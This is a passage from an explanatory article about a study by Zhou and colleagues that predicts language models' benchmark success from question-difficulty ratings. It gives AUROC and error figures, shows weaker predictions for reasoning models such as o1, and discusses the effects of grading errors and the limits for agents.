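| | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Ratings: average error in the predicted rate | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Language model: AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Language model: average error in the predicted rate | 4.3 points | 7.5 points | 12.1 points |

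Predicting the model's average score for every question would give an AUROC of 0.5, no matter how accurately an evaluator had corrected that average. The ratings did much better than that even on new benchmarks, which is good evidence that they capture something general about what makes questions hard. On familiar tasks, they separated successes from failures no better than the language model did, but they did better as the questions became less familiar.

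The predictions were weaker for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too few of their questions were hard enough for the stronger models, and that more varied questions would improve the predictions on new benchmarks, though they haven't yet shown this. Leading models have improved a great deal since o1, so the shortage of hard questions is probably worse for them.

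Grading errors also limit these predictions, since no program can predict a mark that the grader got wrong. Correcting the average score doesn't fix individual marks, so evaluators who want to estimate abilities from individual answers have to correct the wrong marks.

The test is also indirect, because the predictions came from programs trained on the ratings, not from comparing each model's 18 abilities with a question's demands. Some of the ratings measure features other than skill, including how unusual a question is, how much work it contains and how easily a model could guess the answer. According to the researchers, these features account for an important part of the ability to predict success. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the ratings describe questions well than that the ability profiles describe models well. The study tested language models on benchmark questions,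 so it doesn't show whether the same ratings would predict the success of agents, whose results also depend on a scaffold.
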